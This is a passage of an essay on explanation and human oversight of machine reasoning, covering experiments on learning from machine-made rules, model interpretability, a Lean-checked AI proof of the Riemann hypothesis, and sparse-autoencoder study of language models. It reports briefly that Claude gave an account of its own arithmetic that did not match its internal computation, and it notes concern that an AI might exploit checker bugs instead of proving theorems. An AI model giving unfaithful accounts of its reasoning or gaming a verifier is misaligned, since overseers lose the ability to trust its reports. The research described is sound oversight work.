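Students who recognized the relation did better every time. The gap was widest for "ancestor", whose rules are short but refer back to themselves (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). But recognition may be a sign of understanding rather than its cause, because students told to find a name first did not score higher. The page with the first question showed the rules again, so this was an open-book test and did not quite fit the researchers' own definition.

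The experiment also tested whether a new concept makes rules easier to understand. Adding a relation that means "parent" shortens the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but the shorter definition was not generally easier to understand. It helped a little in the hardest version, where the students had only symbols and named the relation last, though this effect was not statistically significant.

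### When a correct rule does harm

Ai and Muggleton's group then looked for the point at which a correct rule stops helping. They wanted a game that people could learn quickly but did not already play well, so they disguised tic-tac-toe as the Island Game. It has nine territories on three islands, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The islands stand for the rows of tic-tac-toe and the resources for its columns and diagonals, so the strategy is the same but players can no longer see the lines.

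A program learned how to win from different positions. Its rules use the idea of a *pair*, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty.

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, create two pairs while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one.
- To win in three moves, create exactly one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and do this in such a way that the next move creates two pairs while the opponent has none.

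All the participants learned what a pair is and then took a first test, in which they chose moves in 15 positions. They practiced on nine more positions with the correct answers, then took a second test of 15. During practice, half of them also got explanations that the researchers had adapted from the program's rules. The main results come from 58 people on an online job marketplace who scored neither very high nor very low on the first test.

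For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in two moves, people who received them did better than those who learned alone (p = 0.028, meaning chance would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100 if the explanations had no effect). For wins in three moves, the two groups started level, and the group with explanations then got worse (p = 0.005). Because the experiment compared three kinds of position, 0.028 is not strong evidence, so the evidence that explanations harmed learning is stronger than the evidence that they helped.

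Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a *cognitive window*, a measurable relative of Michie's human window. It has two bounds, one on how complex a rule is and one on the effort of applying it. The bound on complexity treats learning as a search through all the rules that might be right. Suppose each clause of a rule follows one of *m* templates, contains at most *j* conditions and uses *p* basic concepts. The number of possible rules with *n* clauses is then

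*m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

In the Island Game, *m* is 4 and both *j* and *p* are 2. This allows about a thousand rules with two clauses, a million with four, and 34 billion with seven, which is the length of the rule for winning in three moves. Based on how people described their own strategies, the researchers estimated the limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for a group of students. Someone who learns only part of a seven-clause rule can play worse than someone who just looks ahead.

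The researchers measure effort by adding up the symbols a person has to deal with while applying a rule. A tic-tac-toe board counts as ten, one for each square and one for the board itself, and making a single move on it counts as 34. A rule can help only if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The advice to complete a line doesn't meet this condition because the player still has to find the line. Creating two pairs takes less effort than working through every reply, and the rule is short enough to learn, so it falls inside the window.

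The limits of two and four clauses come from the experiment they are meant to explain, so they still need to be tested on another game. The students' scores add little evidence, because only nine students remained in that comparison and only two had learned alone. In three earlier trials with ordinary tic-tac-toe, the explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers suggest that adults already knew the game and that schoolchildren had too much to take in, but they offered these reasons after seeing the results.

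If long rules overwhelm people, a teacher could start with the parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with sorting in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. People with little programming experience used a balance scale to put fruits in order of weight. One group learned to merge two sorted rows into one, which is part of an efficient sorting method, before learning to sort, while the other learned to sort first. Half of each group saw explanations of merging that came from machine-learned rules.

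Among the 79 people in the analysis, those who had learned merging first were significantly better at sorting. The explanations had no significant effect on either task. The researchers compared each person's weighings with 24 versions of standard sorting algorithms. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the share of sorts that resembled merge sort rose from 2.5 percent in training to 10 percent in the test, so a few people seem to have rediscovered it.

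This agrees with Shapiro and Niblett's approach of building a large rule from parts people already know. However, the timing of the test may have exaggerated the benefit. Everyone took the sorting test last, so the people who learned sorting first had a lesson on merging before the test and more time to forget.

### Seeing inside a simple model

A supervisor usually has to judge a machine's answers one at a time, including the wrong ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studies this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some people were given a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others were given one that used eight features. Within each group, some could see how much the model added for each feature, while others saw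 only the final price. The model's prices for the test apartments were almost always the same in every version, so only the presentation differed.

The researchers asked people to predict the model's price estimates, and those who could see inside the two-feature model did this best. They also measured how closely people followed the model on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. Seeing inside the two-feature model made no significant difference to how closely they followed it, and people would have done better by simply accepting its estimates.

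Finally, they tested whether people would correct an obvious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who could not. The exception was the experiment in which people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they knew there was a model.

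The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In their last experiment, some people also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who did corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing inside the model essentially disappeared. This fits the suspicion, but such a warning requires a person or another program to identify the unusual cases.

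The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom at once. The researchers designed the misleading apartment by reading the model's coefficients and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms, which they note would have been harder with a black box. Transparency hindered participants as they priced one apartment after another, but it helped the researchers, who had time to look for the model's weaknesses in advance.

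Newer studies address related questions with different designs. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted the demand for rental bikes. Those who could see how the model worked had an average error of 108.75, against 115.90 for those who could not, but the difference was not significant. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby et al., 2025) considered neural networks that first identify concepts with human names and then base their answers on them. Furby et al. found that nobody had yet shown that these networks are more interpretable to people than ordinary ones, or that people improve the joint result by correcting the concepts.

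Incorrect explanations seem to have lasting effects on people's accuracy. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified architectural styles with an AI system's help. Wrong explanations made them less accurate both during the task and afterwards, when they worked alone. But this experiment and similar ones measured accuracy, so they cannot show whether people misunderstood the system or merely trusted it too much or too little.

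### Should important decisions require readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks decisions on matters such as bail and medical treatment should use models that people can read. She rejects the usual compromise of using a second program to explain a black-box model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the original model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which.

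Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype one percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. The program also ignores how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. Yet a learning algorithm produced three if-then rules, based on facts such as age and past crimes, that predict new arrests equally well.

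If the readable model is as accurate as the black box, there is no trade-off. Rudin says this is common when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as test results or previous convictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most one percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models made a bigger difference, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then fix. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and that it is unclear whether they are ever necessary.

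The best reply to Rudin is that readability does not guarantee better supervision. The apartment experiments used the kind of short, additive model she recommends, and people who could read it caught fewer errors. Rudin could answer that auditors, defense lawyers and researchers also need to read a model, and that they have more time than its daily users. This answer is convincing for COMPAS but less so for medical images, where, as she acknowledges, interpretability is much harder to define and neural networks are much more accurate than older methods. She hopes to build some interpretability into those networks without losing accuracy, but hospitals must choose among existing systems.

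The philosopher Alex John London opposes a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He points out that medicine has long relied on treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and lithium has been used to stabilize moods for decades, although how it works is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing matters more than an explanation of how something works. If a readable model detects 90 percent of cancers and a black box detects 92 percent, the readable model would miss 200 more cases among 10,000 patients with cancer.

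London's argument depends on what the tests measure. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict which pneumonia patients will die, and the most accurate was a neural network. It ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. In the hospital records they did die less often, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died, and testing the model against the same records would not have revealed the danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

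A supporter of London can respond that the hospital should have tested the decision as well as the prediction, by comparing patients' outcomes with and without the system. Such a trial would probably reveal the problem, but some patients might die first, whereas a doctor who reads the model's weight for asthma can object before anyone goes home. London's comparison with drugs is also less reassuring when a system acts alone, because a doctor who prescribes lithium watches the patient and can stop the treatment. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that nobody can explain.

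## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

London's view that careful testing matters more than explanation is most likely to hold in mathematics, where a check can settle a question for good. In November 2026, computers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. At the time, nobody could explain the whole proof, including the mathematician who released it.

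### Primes and the zeta function

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any point. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number where the count stops. For a trillion, this allows an error of about 1.1 million. Without the hypothesis, mathematicians could not rule out far worse errors among numbers too large for any computer to reach.

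Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis forward in 1859 as a statement about the zeta function. For any number *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

A standard extension gives the function a value at every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real and an imaginary part, so it corresponds to a point on a plane. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½, so they all lie on one vertical line. Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the error in the estimated prime count, and its real part determines how fast the ripple grows. A single zero to the right of the line would make the estimate much worse for large numbers.

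### A four-page note and 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the hypothesis and the matching statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Alpöge released the proof without a paper, only as code for the proof assistant Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge admitted in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

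Alpöge also wrote that a version in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, which he thought inappropriate to post. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) and other news reports repeated the number, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the proof did. Three days later Alpöge said on X that the figure had been a joke. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was about 60,000 pages. By then people on several continents had confirmed the theorem, but no one could check the page count because Alpöge had not released the document.

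Nobody could have reviewed the code by reading it. At ten seconds a line, one reader would need about 47,000 hours to read all 17 million lines, or about 24 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Hard steps would take far longer than ten seconds, and the reader would have forgotten most of the first file before reaching the end.

### How Lean reaches a verdict

Lean treats a proof as an object that has to be of the right kind. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair of a proof of P and a proof of Q, and a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Long proofs combine many such pieces. A small program called the *kernel* uses a fixed set of logical rules to check that each piece fits its place, and rejects the proof if any piece does not.

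The rest of Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs, but nothing counts as proved until the kernel has accepted it. The kernel's check does not depend on who found the proof, or why. Alpöge made his announcement the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Although that timing would be a good reason to distrust a press release, it is no reason to distrust the proof, because anyone with a large enough computer can check it again.

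So people do not have to read the 17 million lines, but they do have to inspect the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms, and the kernel. Eight days before the release, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to do this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He advised asking whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

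### Is it the right theorem?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Buzzard gave the example of someone trying to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of 3 or more. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

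People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a condition in the Riemann hypothesis accidentally excluded every zero, the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

Sometimes the code does not contain the theorem that readers have in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

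The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain. It is two lines of code, which place every zero of the zeta function on Riemann's line, excluding the trivial zeros and the number 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an early draft of the statement didn't exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the omission. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the draft would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true.

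There is good evidence that this definition is right. Loeffler and Stoll published it in a peer-reviewed journal (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025) more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. They also used the same set of definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, a proof that would probably have failed if the definitions were wrong.

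The statements about L-functions came with Alpöge's release and had no such history. These statements, the main theorem and the list of axioms total about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland tested the statements by removing one condition at a time and looking for counterexamples. In two of them, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would let in genuine zeros that are not on the critical line. A careful reader can do this kind of check in an afternoon, but only if they know the subject.

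### Who confirmed the proof

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled the archive on the day of its release. According to his log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), all 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. Another treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the third lets a proof treat objects as equal once it has grouped them together. All three are ordinary assumptions in modern mathematics.

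Lean's kernel had served well for years, but it needed closer attention after AI models became very good at finding software bugs in 2026 and found several in the kernel and in other checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people worried an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen one do this unless somebody asked it to. Still, he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

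No checker found an error in the Riemann proof. Con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a machine running 64 threads, and nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language, took 28 minutes. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one of the constructions in the proof. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

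*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, appeared on 21 November with the endorsement of the main organizations behind both projects. It expresses "full confidence" in the proof and addresses Buzzard's four questions. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and all had obtained the same file of raw proof steps. Two independent tools had compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's definition and found them identical, and several checkers by different programmers had accepted the raw proof. The checks ran on an exported copy that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere with them.

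Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks himself and published his scripts, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Both he and Sutherland used Claude to run the checks, even though Claude had helped write the proof. However, the verdict came from checkers that contain no AI model, and others got the same results without relying on either man's setup.

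This oversight was very valuable, even though the people involved followed almost none of the proof. A single confirmed rejection would have been enough to throw it out. By contrast, the reviewer with 20 seconds per case sees every decision but can change very few of them.

The equipment does limit who can take part. Sutherland's instructions call for about 100 gigabytes of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

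### What nobody can yet explain

The theorem is proved, but people have not learned much about the primes from the proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard told The Register, as quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026).

Alpöge has outlined the idea, which derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most ten solutions.

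Measuring the multiplicity of a polynomial's zero involves taking derivatives, which whole numbers do not have. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive substitute for derivatives, a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. The chain gets longer as the range of primes grows. An expert can see the proof's general direction from this, but not why each part works. Alpöge himself says he is not an expert in the relevant theory.

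The argument also draws on an unusual number of subjects. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared five Lean proofs by sorting their files into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 percent of its links joined steps in different fields. These numbers are rough, because the sorting was automatic and relied on the names of files and theorems, and Zador notes that he is not a mathematician. If the numbers are even approximately right, few people have the training to follow the whole proof. Zador thinks people feel they understand something when a theory is small enough to run in their heads, which is close to Michie's human window.

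The size of the first proof, though, is a poor guide to how hard the theorem is. Alpöge said he expected most of the material to be unnecessary, and on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten version. Their readable edition has about 300,000 lines, and a compact one has 76,000. At ten seconds a line, the readable edition would take about 830 hours to read, or five months of full-time work, compared with 24 years for the first proof. Every kernel that Rubinstein ran on the compact edition accepted it.

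Explanations in ordinary language appeared just as fast. Rubinstein had Claude and two other AI systems write a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms but proves none of them. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof.

The Lean proof's certainty does not extend to an explanation like this, because no kernel has checked its sentences. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes an analysis of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The analysis found that the Lean proof and the written proof did not correspond, so readers could not rely on the Lean check to verify the written version.

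In Humphreys's terms, the Riemann proof is currently opaque to everyone, but ten days of work on it gave no sign that it is essentially opaque. Wiener's "sooner or later" seems a reasonable guess for when people will understand it. The wait also matters less than usual, because a theorem does no harm while people are working it out.

### Earlier proofs that no one could survey

Mathematicians first had this argument over the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that every map contains at least one of them. A computer then worked through the list for more than a thousand hours and established that none of the arrangements could occur in a smallest map that needs five colors, so no such map exists.

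The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 with *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He held that a traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can check it from start to finish. No one had surveyed the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. People accepted that part because they believed the computer was reliable, so their evidence was like that from an experiment. Tymoczko argued that if the four-color theorem counts as proved, then mathematical knowledge can depend on experience, and the meaning of "proof" has changed.

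He illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his theorems in the normal way. Later he justifies some of them only with "Simon says", and the other Martians start accepting this as a proof because he has always been right.

Paul Teller replied the following year that surveyability is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. That seems right, and it fits the difference between following a proof and checking it. But Tymoczko still has a strong point, because people who cannot survey a proof need some other reason to trust it. Proof assistants provide a much better reason than Simon's record. In 2005 Georges Gonthier put the entire four-color proof, including the computer's part, into the proof assistant Coq. After that, a skeptic had to trust one small kernel that many other projects also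 used, instead of a special program written for a single theorem.

Thomas Hales had a more personal reason to want such a check. In 1998 he proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the familiar pyramid used to stack oranges. After years of work, the journal's referees would say only that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct. Hales then organized a formal proof, which ran to 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human labor, according to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced the 13 million lines of that theorem's formal proof in 11 days. That proof is almost as long as Alpöge's, but nobody is much concerned about its length, because mathematicians have understood a human proof of the theorem since the 1990s.

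Some computer proofs may contain nothing to understand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether every whole number could be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A computer with 800 processors took two days to rule out all the colorings, and the proof takes up 200 terabytes, more than 3,000 times as much as the raw Riemann proof. A separate program checked the proof, which consists of case after case. No one has found a reason why the limit should be 7,825, and there may not be one. The Riemann proof, by contrast, contains recognizable lemmas and at least one new idea, so people have something to try to understand.

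### Three other results from the same autumn

Proofs by AI can be readable. In early November 2026, a system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem means that for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs for most inputs. Within weeks, Lean had certified the proof and human experts had read and understood it, as Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

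In October the company Axiom Math finished a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that people had supposedly understood for decades. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are rather like the primes among whole numbers. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages by many authors. Dozens of AI agents formalized it in 24 days, and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Experts had read those pages for years, and the errors probably survived because readers could follow the main ideas and repair small gaps without noticing.

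Yet the statement of the classification is harder to check than that of the Riemann hypothesis, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI and not yet in Mathlib. They include definitions of the *sporadic groups*, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take only about two working days, so people could check them. Until they do, he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

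The third case is a failed proof, which people could read, unlike the one Alpöge released. On the same day as that release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems. McBurnett recounts that some ninety people and their coding agents then put the text into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument turned out to depend on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

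### What a proof is for

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable among mathematicians, and that it should give people insight. In their view, a proof is special because it lets people believe a result without taking anyone's word for it, since any mathematician can in principle go through it alone. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted a proof of it has been told that it is true without seeing why.

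This explains why many mathematicians were unhappy to receive answers they had wanted all their lives, but it has awkward consequences as a definition of proof. Hardly anyone has gone through all 15,000 pages of the classification on their own, and most mathematicians who use it trust the experts. And if Rubinstein's guide is ever completed, Alpöge's code will become a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense without any change to the code. It seems clearer to say that the hypothesis has a proof that people do not yet understand.

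"Empty" is also too strong, because thousands of published results that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answer only if the generalized hypothesis was true. About 106,000 rounds of a simple calculation can now establish with certainty whether a 100-digit number is prime. Computer scientists found a different guaranteed method in 2002, so the practical gain is small, but the example shows that people can use a theorem without knowing why it holds.

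People who are content with certified truth can find support in Hales, who values mathematics above all for its consistency and for its reliability "in support of science and civilization". For an engineer who relies on a theorem, a beautiful proof with an error is worse than a correct proof that nobody enjoys. Within ten days of the release, Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to whole families of related functions, although its result still depends on three published theorems that Lean has not checked. This is the first evidence against the usual objection that proofs that people do not understand are sterile, because only ideas lead to further theorems. Such proofs can evidently lead to new results, at least when AI systems do the work.

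Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, considered this situation three months before it arose. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing a clear account of it, having other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work, and eventually including it in textbooks in its most natural form. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others. Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with verified results accumulating faster than anyone can absorb them.

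Better writing by AI will not necessarily solve this. Tao observes that human authors leave signs of difficulty in a text, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. A polished AI text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. He recalls struggling with Jean Bourgain's papers as a young man, covering them with frustrated notes, and through that effort coming to understand how Bourgain thought.

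His rule of thumb is that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He says a proof that no person can explain should be "viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". By this standard the Riemann proof is incomplete, although it is correct and computer-checked. Alpöge would probably agree, since he described the release as one step and promised to write the argument up properly and give talks on it.

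Tao's position is more useful than a dispute over the word "proof" because it identifies the remaining work and gives credit for doing it. But if mathematicians had applied the rule strictly in November, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have stayed unpublished, and Sernau, Rubinstein and the others could not have started to simplify it. The rule suits journals better than public archives of code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, several of Lean's leading users (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support large-scale formalization but similarly fear that doing it badly, as fast as possible, would cause lasting damage.

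STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a rule much like Tao's. Every submission to the 2027 edition needs a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it added the rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but no author may submit more than five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Even so, the public list had 1,665 entries in November, about twice as many as either of the two previous editions drew. If each video lasted 20 minutes, watching them all would take 555 hours. A video is also an easier test than a live talk, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step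 is true.

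## Explanations of what happens inside language models

People can ask a language model to explain an answer, but the model produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe how the model reached the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

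### Why nobody can read the numbers

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. Dozens of layers then transform the list in turn, each multiplying and adding the numbers using *weights*, which are numbers the model learned in training. The final list gives a probability for every possible next token.

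The company that owns a model can print every weight and activation, and with enough time its engineers could follow each multiplication. They still could not interpret the result, because nobody assigned meanings to the numbers.

Researchers began by looking at single neurons, the units in a network that each output one number. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, but a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this if each concept is a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other can far exceed the number of dimensions. Concepts stored this way hardly interfere with each other as long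 as few of them are active at once. Researchers call such a direction a *feature*, and the concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero were also directions.

To find features, researchers train a second, simpler network called a *sparse autoencoder*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one on a tiny language model with a single layer. The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. The autoencoder approximates each activation *x* as a sum:

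*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the direction of a feature, each *f* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the directions to bring the sum close to the real activation. It also penalizes total feature activity, which pushes most of the *f*s to zero. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

Many of the features were easy to recognize. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to transport links such as ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Features also affect what the model writes. Anthropic briefly let the public try a version with the bridge feature turned up, which mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

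### Thirty-four million features

The largest autoencoder in the 2024 work had 33,554,432 features. One person spending a minute on each would need about 559,000 hours, or 280 working years, to look at them all.

That figure includes "dead" features, about 65 percent of the total, which did not respond once in a sample of ten million tokens. Skipping them reduces the job to about 98 years. The researchers chose the number of features, so it is not a count of the concepts in Claude. They also trained smaller autoencoders on the same model, with about one million and four million features. Someone who finished the job would still not have seen everything, because the features accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations, which could leave up to 35 percent undescribed.

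A supervisor who cares about only one answer has less to read. An answer of 100 tokens involves up to 30,000 feature activations. Reading about each for a minute would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The actual time would be shorter because many features recur from one token to the next.

### Descriptions written by another model

OpenAI had already tried to automate this reading in May 2023. It used GPT-4, then its best model, to describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The procedure had three steps:

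- GPT-4 received passages of text that showed how strongly a neuron had responded to each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.
- GPT-4 then received only the description and some passages, and predicted the neuron's response to each token.
- The researchers compared the predictions with the real responses. A score of 1 meant that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and a score near 0 meant that the description was useless.

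This lets people check a description without trusting the model that wrote it. Most descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Low scores are roughly what one would expect from superposition, since a short description cannot cover a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

Features are easier to describe. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text that activated a feature fitted its description, using about 1,000 examples for each feature. For the four features they examined most closely, the examples that caused the strongest activation all fitted. Examples that caused weaker activation fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, also responded weakly to other bridges and monuments. They had picked these four features because they were easy to describe,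 so the result is weak evidence about the millions of others.

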